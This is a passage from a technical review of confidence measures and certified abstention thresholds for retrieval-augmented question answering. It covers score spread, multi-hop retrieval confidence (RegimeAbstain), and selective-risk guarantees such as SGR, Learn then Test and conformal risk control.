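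The researchers conclude that switching from score level to score distribution matters five to ten times as much as which of the five distribution measures is used. That holds for most of the neural retrievers, but NQC does worse than the top score on BEIR for SBERT (0.713 against 0.718) and ReasonIR (0.583 against 0.621). Someone who runs a neural retriever and has no labelled queries would do better to start with s1 − s25 or LSMV.

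The advantage is also uneven across datasets. Averaged over the retrievers, s1 − s25 beats the top score on 23 of the 28 datasets, and its largest loss in AUROC is 0.055, on TEMPO's quantitative finance questions. Half of the average gain on BRIGHT comes from two of its 12 datasets. The AUROC rises from 0.523 to 0.770 on one set of theorem questions and from 0.452 to 0.629 on biology, while the average gain on the other ten datasets is 0.042. On TEMPO's law questions, the top score is worse than guessing, and s1 − s25 raises the AUROC to only 0.511.

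### Why a near miss can score highly

The phrase "Magnitude Mirage" in the paper's title refers to a high top score for a passage that matches the query's subject but breaks one of its conditions. Holdcroft and colleagues attribute this to training, which rewards closeness in meaning and does not explicitly represent logical, mathematical or temporal constraints. Many of the irrelevant passages used to train a bi-encoder are about a different subject entirely. The model can often rule these out by topic alone, so it is trained less on distinguishing passages that differ only in a date, a quantity or a "not".

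Suppose an employee asks for the mileage rate in 2019, and the handbook has the rates for 2022, 2023 and 2024 on separate pages. All three pages are on the right topic, so they might score 0.82, 0.81 and 0.81. Each would pass a minimum score of 0.75, although none contains the answer. If the handbook also had a page for 2019, that page might score slightly higher than the others because its year matches the question. The differences between the scores of passages on the same topic can therefore help show whether one of them has the answer, even when all the scores are high.

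Like the top-two margin, however, spread can be large even when no page answers the question. If the handbook's only page about mileage is for 2024, that page will score far above the others, even for a question about another year.

The results support only part of the explanation. Spread's average advantage is 0.071 on BRIGHT and 0.078 on TEMPO, compared with 0.059 on BEIR. If unmet conditions were the main reason that spread works better, the difference between BEIR and the other two would be much larger. From BEIR to BRIGHT, the AUROC of the top score falls by 0.137 and that of s1 − s25 by 0.126, so both measures do worse on the harder queries by almost the same amount. Much of the advantage must come from something that also affects ordinary queries. The most likely cause is that the overall level of the scores varies from one query to the next. Subtracting one score from another for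 the same query removes this variation.

### From retrieved passages to right answers

Holdcroft and colleagues also tested whether the measures predict correct answers, using BRIGHT's 1,384 queries. For each query and retriever, they gave the top five passages to Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight language model, and told it not to refuse. GPT-4o judged the answer against passages that BRIGHT marks as relevant. The researchers sorted the queries by confidence and computed accuracy for the most confident 10%, 25% and 50%, averaged over the retrievers.

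| Confidence score | 10% coverage | 25% coverage | 50% coverage | No abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top score | 65.8% | 65.6% | 64.5% | 63.5% |
| s1 − s25 | 74.1% | 71.0% | 68.8% | 63.5% |

Abstaining based on s1 − s25 lowers the selective risk from 36.5% to 25.9%, but leaves nine in ten queries unanswered. With the penalties from the earlier example, 10 for a wrong answer and 1 for abstaining, the average penalty for answering the most confident tenth would be 2.6 per query, so the system would do better to abstain on every query.

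The AUROC for answer correctness averages only 0.573 for s1 − s25 and 0.513 for the top score. The ten-point gain in accuracy at 10% coverage looks more impressive because it comes from the queries with the largest spread, where the measure is most informative. It is also less certain, since 10% coverage leaves only 138 queries per retriever, which gives each retriever's accuracy a margin of error of about seven points. Averaging over retrievers reduces this error less than it would with independent samples, because all of them are tested on the same 1,384 queries.

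The AUROC is lower for answers than for retrieval success on BRIGHT, where it was 0.622. This is unsurprising because the language model receives five passages rather than 25, and retrieval success does not guarantee a right answer.

The paper reports a sample of 19,376 query-retriever pairs for this test, given as 11 × 1,384, but that product is 15,224. The correct factor is 14, which matches the 14 retrievers listed in the detailed results. The three additional retrievers are Instructor-XL, Nomic and Qwen2.

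The extra retrievers increase the average advantage of spread over the top score at 10% coverage from 5.2 points to 8.3. With Qwen2, accuracy at this coverage was only 39.1% for the queries with the highest top scores, compared with 76.8% for those with the largest spread. Qwen2's top score has an AUROC of 0.429, with a confidence interval entirely below 0.5, so an operator who trusted high scores from this model would have kept the worse answers. For the 11 retrievers in the main experiment alone, average accuracy is 68.1% with the top score and 73.3% with s1 − s25. BM25 and RaDeR did better with the top score at this coverage.

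All these figures depend on one language model and one judge. Holdcroft and colleagues leave open whether the gains hold for other models and prompts.

### Predictors that work on one collection and fail on another

The uneven results across datasets fit an older pattern. Chifu and colleagues tested predictors on four standard collections by how closely they followed nDCG, which scores a ranking higher when relevant documents are near the top. For NQC with BM25, the correlation was 0.354 on ROBUST, which is largely news and government documents, and 0.380 on GOV2, a crawl of government websites. On two other web collections, WT10G and MS MARCO, it was 0.067 and −0.010, both indistinguishable from zero.

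Across all the combinations tested, the choice of collection accounted for about 41% of the variation in these correlations, and the choice of ranker for about 2%. A published result may therefore be a poor guide to how well a predictor will work on an operator's own documents, even if the retriever is the same.

Combining predictors helped in some cases. On MS MARCO with BM25, none of four classic predictors correlated significantly with nDCG, but a linear regression on all four reached a correlation of 0.364. On other data, *Your Retriever Already Knows* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.856 for learned features that mostly describe the shape of the score list. But the gains were marginal when Chifu and colleagues used predictions to choose a ranking method for each query.

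### Predicting the answer instead of the ranking

Several studies from 2026 predict answer quality directly. *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald, 2026) used 3,610 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset. Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, answered each question from the top two passages. The study predicted each answer's F1 score, which measures its word overlap with a reference answer.

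The table gives the rank correlation between each predictor and F1. Answer perplexity is higher when the model assigned lower probability to the words of its answer, so its sign is reversed here to make higher values mean more confidence.

| Predictor | BM25 | BM25 with a reranker | E5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQC | 0.06 | −0.13 | 0.12 |
| Top score | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Retrieval predictors combined | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
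| Answer perplexity | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Retrieval predictors and answer perplexity | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| All features | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

Here the top score beats NQC in every column, the opposite of what Holdcroft and colleagues found for most neural retrievers. The retriever does not explain the difference, because both experiments include E5, and on BEIR its NQC had a higher AUROC than its top score (0.770 against 0.736). The experiments also differ in their questions, their method of computing NQC and the outcome they predict. The evidence for using score spread rather than score level is therefore much stronger for predicting retrieval success than for predicting answer quality.

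The retrieval scores and the model's confidence together predict answer quality better than either does alone, so they also seem to contain different information. The last row adds the perplexity of the retrieved text and measures of its readability and general quality, which contribute little. The combinations also need labels to fit their weights, and the researchers used 8,757 other questions for this.

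Retrieval predictors do not carry over well to answers, partly because a better ranking does not always produce a better answer. Arabzadeh, Drozdov and colleagues (2026), in *Can QPP Choose the Right Query Variant?*, had a language model write 30 versions of each of 56 queries and ran every version through retrieval and generation. The version with the best ranking often did not give the best answer. Predictors could still pick versions that gave better answers than the original query, and simple pre-retrieval predictors often did this as well as post-retrieval ones, which need more computation.

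The opposite was true when the task was to predict whether retrieval would improve an answer. *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (Dado, Carmel and Kurland, 2026) compared answers with and without retrieved passages. On HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that combine several facts, retrieval made more than 30% of the answers worse. Pre-retrieval predictors failed completely to identify these cases, and some measures based on retrieval scores had limited success. A trained model that used the question and passages did substantially better, and models that also used the generated answers did best.

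Predictors that use the answer need more compute, because the language model must finish writing before the system can decide whether to abstain. Dado and colleagues found that using the model's internal state just before it starts to answer takes less compute and recovers much of the benefit, though operators need access to that state.

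## Questions that need several documents

Holdcroft and colleagues counted a search as successful if it found one relevant passage. That is too lenient for multi-hop questions, which take several steps to answer and usually need a different passage for each step. Bacellar tested whether one can detect from retrieval scores that one of those passages is missing. Bacellar's system, RegimeAbstain, computes a confidence from eight statistics of the scores and the length of the question, and abstains when that confidence is too low. The top-two margin, one of the eight statistics, contributes almost nothing.

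### A clear first passage and a missing second

*BridgeRAG* (Bacellar, 2026) gives the example "Who is the spouse of the actor who played the Terminator?" The system needs a passage about Arnold Schwarzenegger, to identify the actor, and one about Maria Shriver. The question's wording points to Schwarzenegger but not to Shriver. Suppose the Schwarzenegger passage scores 0.71 and the next one, about another action film, scores 0.52. The 0.19 margin suggests a clear winner, but the passage with the answer may still be far down the list.

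Other questions have the opposite problem, in that the margin may be close to zero even though the search found everything. Ho, Nguyen and colleagues give an example in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020): "Who was born first, Albert Einstein or Abraham Lincoln?" The question names both people, so both biographies can score highly. In *Regime-Conditional Retrieval* (2026), Bacellar divides two-step questions into two regimes according to whether they name the subject of the second step. RegimeAbstain takes its name from this distinction.

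Retrieval often finds only some of the passages a question needs. Bacellar (2026), in *Calibrated Fusion for Heterogeneous Graph-Vector Retrieval in Multi-Hop QA*, ran a plain vector search on 1,000 questions from MuSiQue, a dataset of chained single-step questions. The top five passages included at least one needed passage for 98.5% of the questions, but every needed passage for only 37.6%. On average, the search found 77.9% of the needed passages for two-step questions and 46.2% for four-step questions.

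### What the failure rate counts

Bacellar's main error measure is the Confident-Wrong-Answer Rate (CWAR). The system accepts a query when its confidence score is at least τ, and

CWAR(τ) = accepted queries with a needed passage missing from the top five / all accepted queries

This is selective risk with incomplete retrieval, rather than a wrong answer, counted as the error. The experiment did not grade any generated answers.

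Other results also show that retrieving the right passage doesn't guarantee a right answer. In *Per-Query Gating of LLM Rerankers for Multi-Hop Retrieval* (Bacellar, 2026), a reranker increased the share of questions with the final passage in the top five by 17.7 percentage points on one dataset, but the answers' F1 score rose by only 8.3 points. According to *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026), nearly half of the failures at individual steps on MuSiQue would remain even if the retriever always found the right passage.

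Bacellar does not always keep to this distinction, and interprets a CWAR of 31.7% on HoVer, a dataset of claims to verify, as meaning that over a third of verified claims are incorrect. The figure is below a third, and it measures missing passages. The test also used only claims that HoVer labels as supported by the evidence.

### Nine features and one score

Bacellar tested two kinds of pipeline. The simpler one, dense retrieval, compares the question with the passages by cosine similarity and returns the top five. The other, BridgeRAG, searches twice. After the first search, a language model reads the top passage and writes three new queries for the second search. In the Terminator example, these queries could be about Schwarzenegger's wife. The language model then judges 20 candidates using the question and the top passage from the first search, and the system returns the best five.

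RegimeAbstain uses five features from the first search:

- the top score
- the top-two margin
- the mean of the three highest scores
- the entropy of the scores, which is highest when they are all equal
- the lift, which is the top score divided by the mean of the 50 highest scores

Three more features are the top score, top-two margin and entropy of the second search. The ninth is the number of words in the question. A pipeline with only one search has six features.

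Bacellar emphasises that the features need no additional call to a language model. That is true for BridgeRAG, which already calls a language model to write the second set of queries. An operator with a simpler pipeline would have to add that call to get the three second-search features.

The system standardises each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The Retrieval Confidence Score (RCS) is a logistic function of the results, x₁ to x₉:

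RCS = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₉x₉))

Bacellar fitted the weights and the constant b on labelled queries by minimising

−Σ [ y log(RCS) + (1 − y) log(1 − RCS) ]

where y is 1 if the top five contain every needed passage and 0 otherwise. The loss grows quickly for confident mistakes. A failed search costs 0.92 if the RCS was 0.6 and 2.30 if it was 0.9.

### When abstention can help

Bacellar's Theorem 1 shows that the best possible score built from such features outperforms random abstention if and only if the features carry mutual information about success. This means that knowing the features must change the estimated chance of success for at least some queries. Performance here is the area under the accuracy-coverage curve, which plots the share of accepted queries with complete retrieval against coverage. The area is the average of this share over all coverage levels.

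The proof has two directions. If the features carry no information about whether retrieval will succeed, the best estimate for every query is the overall success rate, so no threshold can do better than choosing queries at random. If they do carry information, some queries have an above-average chance of success, and accepting only those raises the success rate. For example, if retrieval succeeds for 60% of all queries, but the features identify half of the queries for which it succeeds 80% of the time, answering only that half cuts the failure rate among answered queries from 40% to 20%.

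The theorem is correct, but it doesn't establish how much information a set of features carries or whether a logistic model fitted on 500 queries will capture it. It also doesn't guarantee maximal gains for pipelines with an LLM judge, although Bacellar writes that it does. Only an experiment can show how large the gains are.

### Results in five conditions

The test sets contained 514 questions from MuSiQue, 491 from 2WikiMultiHopQA (2Wiki) and 993 claims from HoVer. The table gives the area under the accuracy-coverage curve for each confidence score, sorted from highest to lowest by the first column. "Judge" stands for BridgeRAG and "dense" for the simpler pipeline.

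| Confidence score | MuSiQue, judge | 2Wiki, judge | HoVer, dense | MuSiQue, dense | 2Wiki, dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCS | 0.790 | 0.947 | 0.873 | 0.556 | 0.649 |
| Lift | 0.776 | 0.902 | 0.825 | 0.525 | 0.571 |
| Top score raised to a power | 0.774 | 0.912 | 0.839 | 0.510 | 0.480 |
| Top score | 0.751 | 0.912 | 0.839 | 0.510 | 0.480 |
| Query length (shorter is better) | 0.751 | 0.947 | 0.742 | 0.426 | 0.526 |
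| Entropy | 0.743 | 0.849 | 0.741 | 0.535 | 0.490 |
| Small neural network | 0.742 | 0.928 | 0.878 | 0.557 | 0.643 |
| Top-two margin | 0.724 | 0.893 | 0.730 | 0.412 | 0.420 |
| Random | 0.576 | 0.841 | 0.661 | 0.366 | 0.402 |
| *Failure rate without abstention* | 39.5% | 14.5% | 31.7% | 62.1% | 58.3% |

RCS has the largest area, or one within the margin of error of the largest, in all five conditions. The top-two margin has a smaller area than the top score in all five.

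One of the areas reported for MuSiQue with the judge looks wrong. Raising positive scores to a power does not change their order, so it cannot change the area. The two areas are identical in four other conditions, but here they are 0.774 and 0.751. If 0.774 is the correct figure for the top score, the margin is even further behind.

The areas are hard to compare between columns because the failure rates differ so much. With a success rate of p, random abstention has an expected area of p. A perfect score would accept only successes until coverage reached p, after which the success rate would fall as p / coverage. This gives an area of p − p ln p. As with nAUC, the share of the possible improvement that a score achieves is then

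(area − p) / (−p ln p)

| Confidence score | MuSiQue, judge | 2Wiki, judge | HoVer, dense | MuSiQue, dense | 2Wiki, dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-two margin | 39% | 28% | 18% | 9% | 1% |
| Top score | 48% | 43% | 60% | 36% | 17% |
| RCS | 61% | 69% | 73% | 48% | 64% |

Bacellar argues that failures are harder to predict in dense retrieval, and contrasts a "small gap" between RCS and random abstention on dense MuSiQue with a "large gap" for the judge. The gaps are in fact similar, at 0.190 and 0.214 respectively. On the rescaled measure, dense MuSiQue is the hardest condition, but HoVer, which also uses dense retrieval, is the easiest, so dense retrieval alone can't explain the difficulty. The results on dense MuSiQue are still poor in practice, because an area of 0.556 means that even with RCS, the accepted queries have complete evidence only 56% of the time, averaged over coverage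 levels.

### The margin adds almost nothing

The margin may do poorly on these questions because a wide margin gives little information about the second passage, and a narrow one may mean that two needed passages both scored well, as the Terminator and Einstein questions illustrate. Bacellar did not test this explanation, but it is likelier than a mismatch between the margin and the passages that determine success. That mismatch exists with the judge, where the margin describes the first search but success depends on the five passages the judge selects later. In the dense conditions, both refer to the same list, yet the margin does even worse.

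Removing the margin from the full model changes the area by +0.001 on MuSiQue with the judge and by −0.002 on HoVer. This comparison alone would be weak evidence that the margin is unhelpful, because the features overlap. Removing the top score from the MuSiQue model makes no difference either, presumably because the lift and the mean of the top three carry much of the same information. The margin also performs poorly when used alone, which strengthens the evidence that it is unhelpful here.

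Two other experiments support the same conclusion. In *Per-Query Gating*, Bacellar used the margin to decide when a system could skip a compute-intensive reranker without losing needed passages. In eight of nine combinations of dataset and list length, the system could skip at most 2.1% of reranker calls. In the ninth, the initial search already succeeded for about 95% of questions.

Goswami (2026), in *When Does Evidence-Graph Structure Predict Answer Correctness?*, graded final answers, which makes the result more directly relevant to users. On 400 multi-hop queries, the margin's AUROC was 0.413, worse than guessing, while the retrieval score's was 0.611. The margin did poorly partly because of how it treated queries for which the system found no complete chain of facts. In a rerun restricted to complete chains, a version of the margin reached 0.479 and the retrieval score reached 0.643.

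### Answering half the questions

On MuSiQue with the judge, RCS reduces the failure rate from 39.5% to 24.9% at 70% coverage and to 20.6% at 50% coverage. At 50% coverage, the system accepts 257 questions, about 53 of which lack a needed passage. It rejects about 150 failed searches and about 107 successful ones.

Lift alone achieves much of the reduction without a trained model. Its failure rate at 50% coverage is 23.3%, or about seven more failures than with the trained model. With 257 accepted questions, each failure rate has a margin of error of about five percentage points. These figures come from ranking the test questions and taking the top half, which is easier than setting a threshold in advance that holds for new queries.

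On the same 514 questions, sorted into ten bins of equal size, RCS had an expected calibration error of 0.035. With about 51 questions per bin, a perfectly calibrated score would have an error of roughly 0.04 to 0.05 by chance, so the result shows no sign of miscalibration, but the test could not have detected a small one. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, was 0.183, compared with 0.239 for predicting the average success rate for every question.

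These are the probabilities that retrieval is complete, so an RCS of 0.9 does not satisfy Chow's rule when the required chance of a right answer is 90%.

### Transfer to other questions

A model that Bacellar fitted on MuSiQue and applied unchanged to 2Wiki had an area of 0.942, almost the same as the 0.947 of a model fitted on 2Wiki. Bacellar takes this as confirmation that the features capture structure that doesn't depend on the domain, but the evidence is narrower because both datasets draw on Wikipedia and the pipeline was the same. The area also depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't show whether the probabilities are accurate. The transferred probabilities could well be too low for 2Wiki, since retrieval fails almost three times as often on MuSiQue, and Bacellar gives no calibration figures for this case.

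Goswami kept the questions the same and changed the retrieval setup. A trained confidence model had an area of 0.828 when its training scores came from the same setup it was tested on, but only 0.696 when they came from a setup with a different embedding model and scoring formula. Other changes of setup lowered the area less, but an operator who replaces the retriever should expect to refit the model.

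An independent replication of RegimeAbstain would be valuable because Bacellar is its sole author and also designed the judge pipeline. Some details need checking. A footnote lists two needed passages for every MuSiQue question, but *ConRAG* (2026) lists 760 three-step and 405 four-step questions among the 2,417 in the validation set, with one supporting passage per step. In *Per-Query Gating*, Bacellar withdrew an earlier headline result after an independent review found that it relied partly on gold labels and on the wrong target passages. This isn't evidence that RegimeAbstain has the same errors, but it shows that an outside check can overturn a main result.

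### Why query length works so well

On 2Wiki with the judge, query length alone does as well as the full model. On MuSiQue, removing length lowers the area from 0.790 to 0.778, the largest drop from removing any one feature. The remaining eight features together are hardly better than lift alone, which reaches 0.776.

Bacellar attributes this to longer questions containing more clauses, which make the language model more likely to write a bad query for the second search. How the datasets were built suggests another reason. Ho and colleagues generated the 2Wiki questions from templates. In one type, a question might ask which of two films has the director who was born first. These questions average 17 words and need four passages, whereas the other three types average 8 to 12 words and need two. The list holds only five passages, so a question that needs four leaves room for one mistake. The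 model may therefore use length mostly as a sign of which template produced the question.

*MuSiQue* (2021) sets length limits that depend on the number of steps, so length and number of steps are linked there too. Comparing long and short questions with the same number of steps would help separate the two explanations, but Bacellar does not report such a comparison.

Length can increase with the number of steps and still matter little to a model. In *HoVer* (2020), claims average 19.0 tokens (words or punctuation marks) for two steps, 24.2 for three and 31.6 for four. Removing length from the HoVer model worsens the result by only 0.002, while removing the mean of the top three scores worsens it by 0.026. For HoVer, the scores seem to contain most of the information that length could add.

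Questions asked at work don't follow templates. "Who is the deputy of the head of payroll?" has nine words but may need two passages. "I joined in March and work three days a week at the Leeds office, so how many days of annual leave do I get?" has 24 words, and one passage may be enough. A model trained to give longer questions lower confidence scores would tend to score the second question below the first, even though the first may need more passages. Before using such a score in a new domain, an operator should refit it on local queries and check whether long questions fail more often there.

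## Choosing a threshold that holds on new queries

An operator has to choose a threshold on labelled queries and then apply it to unlabelled ones. Bacellar measured how often such a threshold still meets its target. He pooled the 1,000 MuSiQue questions from the pipeline with the judge and randomly split them in half 2,000 times. Each time, he fitted the confidence score and chose the threshold on one half, then measured coverage and failures on the other. A search again counts as a failure if a needed passage is missing from the top five. Without abstention, 40.7% of the searches in this pool failed.

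### Why the obvious rule misses its target

The obvious rule is to take the lowest threshold whose failure rate on the calibration half is within the target α:

τ* = min { τ : failures among answered queries / answered queries ≤ α }

The table compares this naive rule with Selection with Guaranteed Risk (SGR), a more careful method explained below. "Missed" is the share of splits in which the failure rate on the other half exceeded the target. The last column shows the share of splits in which SGR found no acceptable threshold and abstained on every query.

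| Target | Naive: missed | Naive: coverage | SGR: missed | SGR: coverage | SGR: no threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 56.1% | 79.5% | 6.3% | 64.1% | 0.0% |
| 25% | 60.7% | 67.5% | 7.3% | 42.2% | 5.8% |
| 20% | 64.0% | 51.4% | 6.5% | 9.0% | 60.0% |
| 15% | 67.3% | 35.4% | 3.9% | 0.8% | 93.3% |

The naive rule picks the threshold at which the measured failure rate just reaches the target, so sampling noise alone would push the failure rate on new queries above the target about half the time. At the 20% target, the system answers about 257 of 500 queries, which gives the measured rate a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 257), or 2.5 percentage points.

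The failure rate exceeds the target in more than half of splits because the rule searches hundreds of thresholds and keeps the lowest one that passes. This favours thresholds where the calibration half happens to contain few failures. The failure rate does not fall steadily as the threshold rises, so a single chance dip can let a threshold pass when it is too low. In Bacellar's test sets, the rate rose at 19 of 100 steps on MuSiQue and at 51 of 100 on 2Wiki. Fitting the confidence score on the same half probably also makes the estimated failure rate somewhat too low. Depending on the target, the failure rate was more than two percentage points too high in 30–46% of splits.

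### An upper bound instead of an estimate

A safer rule asks how high the true error rate could plausibly be. Suppose the system answers n calibration queries and k of them are errors. The exact binomial upper bound, also called the Clopper-Pearson bound, is the value b that solves

Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ

The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer errors if the true error rate is b. If the true rate were above b, that probability would be less than δ, so the operator can rule out such rates with confidence 1 − δ.

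With no errors in 50 answered queries, the sum has one term, and (1 − b)⁵⁰ = 0.05 gives b = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 0.058, so the upper bound on the error rate is about 5.8% at 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 1% takes 299 answered queries without an error. Simpler formulas give looser bounds. A common version of Hoeffding's inequality adds √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) to the measured error rate, which gives 19% for the same 50 queries.

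This bound is valid for one threshold fixed in advance. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, extended it to a search over thresholds, and their method is the SGR of the table. In Bacellar's version, it works as follows:

1. Sort the m calibration queries by confidence.
2. Take the confidence of the query in the middle of the list as the threshold, and count the answered queries and the errors among them.
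3. Compute the upper bound b, using δ / ⌈log₂ m⌉ in place of δ.
4. If b is within the target, the threshold passes, and the search continues among lower thresholds, which answer more queries. Otherwise it continues among higher ones.
5. After ⌈log₂ m⌉ steps, use the lowest threshold that passed. If none did, abstain on every query.

Each step halves the remaining list, so 500 queries take nine steps. With δ = 0.10, the chance that a given bound is too low is at most 0.10 / 9, or about 0.011, so the chance that any of the nine is too low is at most 0.10. The guarantee therefore covers whichever threshold the search selects, even if the error rate goes up and down along the list. Dividing δ this way makes each bound looser. With 50 answers and no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 8.6%, compared with 4.5% for a single threshold fixed in advance.

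### The cost in coverage

SGR missed its target in 4–7% of the splits, within the 10% that Bacellar allowed. At the 30% target, it answered 64.1% of queries, while the naive rule answered 79.5%. At the 20% target, it certified no threshold in 60% of the splits, and average coverage fell to 9.0%.

Under the binomial bound, if the system answers 250 calibration queries and the allowance is 0.011, meeting a 20% target requires at most 35 failures, a measured rate of 14%. Bacellar's score had a failure rate of 20.6% at half coverage on the original test set, so its measured rate rarely falls as low as 14%. Geifman and El-Yaniv had an easier problem. Their image classifier was wrong on about 6.5% of pictures, and with about 5,000 labelled pictures they certified an error rate of 1% while answering 79% of pictures, even with δ = 0.001.

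The low miss rates at strict targets can mislead, because a system that abstains on every query cannot miss its target. At the 15% target, SGR found a threshold in only about 134 of the 2,000 splits, and about 78 of those (58%) missed the target on the other half. Part of this is noise, since these systems answered only about 60 test queries each. But the guarantee only limits the chance that SGR finds a threshold and that threshold is bad. It doesn't ensure that 90% of the thresholds SGR finds are good, and this difference matters most when SGR rarely finds one.

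The theorem also requires the operator to fit the confidence score on different data from those used for the bound. Bacellar used the same half for both, as an operator short of labels might, so the proof does not guarantee the low miss rates, which are an experimental result for this dataset.

### Testing thresholds in a fixed order

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of a threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. The null hypothesis for each candidate threshold is that its error rate exceeds the target α. The p-value is the probability of k or fewer errors in n answers if the error rate were exactly α, and a threshold is certified if its p-value is small. With 35 errors in 250 answers and a target of 20%, the p-value is about 0.009.

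With many candidate thresholds, some will pass by luck. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing δ by the number of candidates. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) treats every calibration score as a candidate, so with 500 scores and δ = 0.10, each gets an allowance of 0.0002. At that level, 50 answers without an error certify only that the error rate is at most 15.7%.

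Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing δ among the candidates. The operator sets the order in advance, usually from the strictest threshold down, tests each candidate at the full δ and stops at the first failure. The procedure can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, which has a probability of at most δ. Fifty answers with no errors therefore still certify an error rate of at most 4.5% at δ = 0.10. However, an early candidate that fails by chance ends the search, so the first thresholds must allow enough answers to have a fair chance of passing.

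Bacellar tried this too, on a grid of thresholds from 0.99 down to 0, skipping those that answered fewer than 30 calibration queries. At targets of 25% and 30%, coverage was 49% and 71%, higher than SGR's 42% and 64%, but 13–21% of splits missed the target. Bacellar points to sampling noise in the test half, which can make a good threshold appear to miss. Fitting the score on the calibration half could also have contributed, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

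*COIN* (2025), a method for selective question answering, omits the correction for multiple tests because it assumes that the error rate never falls as the system answers more queries. This assumption is plausible for a good confidence score, but an operator can't verify it from a few hundred noisy labels, and fixed-sequence testing doesn't require it.

### Guarantees that hold on average

SGR and Learn then Test give high-probability guarantees: for at least 1 − δ of the calibration sets an operator might draw, the resulting threshold meets the target or the system abstains. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, offer a guarantee on the average instead. Their method extends conformal prediction, a family of techniques that assume only that calibration and new queries are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. For a loss between 0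 and 1 it picks the least strict threshold with

(total loss on m calibration queries + 1) / (m + 1) ≤ α

Adding 1 amounts to assuming the worst case for the new query. The expected loss on that query is then at most α, averaged over draws of both the new query and the calibration set.

Suppose ten companies calibrate the same system on different samples, and five end up with a true error rate of 16% and five with 24%. The average is 20%, as guaranteed, but half of the companies exceed that target. With a high-probability guarantee at δ = 0.10, we would expect at most one company in ten to exceed it, though the guarantee wouldn't limit by how much. The high-probability guarantee is more useful to an operator who calibrates once and then runs the system for months. The average guarantee needs less data because it adds only one error to the count.

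Conformal risk control also requires a loss that never rises as the threshold gets stricter. The share of all queries answered wrongly meets this requirement, because a stricter threshold can only turn a wrong answer into an abstention. Selective risk, the share of answered queries that are wrong, can rise when a stricter threshold removes right answers, so it doesn't qualify. The two rates can differ widely. With 499 calibration queries and a target of 10%, the formula permits 49 wrong answers. If the system answers only 200 of the queries, 49 wrong answers give a selective risk of 24.5%.

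Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, adapts the method to selective risk by assigning a loss of 0 to a right answer, α to an abstention and 1 to a wrong answer. The average loss is at most α exactly when selective risk is at most α. Because this loss can rise or fall as the threshold changes, the guarantee includes an extra term that depends on how many places the threshold moves along the sorted list when one calibration query is removed. The term is small when the confidence score ranks queries well.

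*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows that such instability can break a guarantee. An earlier method, Linear Expectation Constraints, answers as many queries as possible while keeping the number of calibration errors at least one below α times the number of answers, where α is the target risk. Wang and colleagues constructed a distribution on which the method's selective risk can be calculated exactly. With 25 calibration points and a target of 20%, the risk is 20.8%, so the method can't be guaranteed to meet its target on every distribution. They also note that an extra term in the average loss raises selective risk by that term divided by coverage, the fraction of queries answered. A term of 0.01 therefore adds 0.10 to the selective risk of a system that answers a tenth of its queries.

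Their remedy starts from a safe threshold, certified on separate data, and lets the final search go only a limited number of places beyond it. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, with a 20% error target, Qwen2.5-32B answered 67.3% of questions at the safe threshold and 77.5% at the extended one. The error rate at the extended threshold was 7.8%, far below the target, which shows how cautious the method is. With the better of the method's two variants, models answered between 0.4% and 39% of questions on TriviaQA. Models answered more questions with Learn then Test in 51 of 60 comparisons, so the new method is mainly of theoretical interest for now.

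### The least abstention possible

Before labelling hundreds of queries for a certificate, an operator can check whether the target is realistic. Let μ be the average loss without abstention, M the largest possible loss on one query, and p the coverage. The answered queries may contribute at most αp to the average, and the others at most M(1 − p). Therefore

μ ≤ αp + M(1 − p)

p ≤ (M − μ) / (M − α)

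abstention = 1 − p ≥ (μ − α) / (M − α)

Kotte (2026) gives this proof in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* and shows that a perfect confidence score can reach the limit. M is 1 when retrieval is judged only as complete or incomplete. With the 39.5% failure rate of Bacellar's original test set and a 20% target, the minimum rejection rate is (0.395 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20), or 24.4%. For 1,000 queries with 395 failures, a perfect score would reject 244 failures and nothing else, leaving 151 failures among 756 answers, or just under 20%.

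In the re-splits, where 40.7% of searches failed, the minimum abstention rate at this target is 25.9%. The naive rule abstained on 48.6% of queries, and SGR on 91.0%. Roughly 23 points of abstention therefore come from the confidence score's imperfect ranking, and another 42 from requiring a guarantee with only 500 labels. At the 30% target, the minimum is 15.3%, and the two additions are about 5 and 15 points. A better confidence score would reduce both additions, since it would lower the failure rate among answered queries and make that rate easier to certify. More labels would reduce only the abstention added by the guarantee.

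Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target error rate, with targets from 5% to 20%, and could certify a threshold in only 80 of them using the best of three bounds. On Natural Questions without retrieved passages, the models were wrong 80% of the time on average, so meeting a 10% target requires abstaining on at least 78% of questions.

### From retrieval to the final answer

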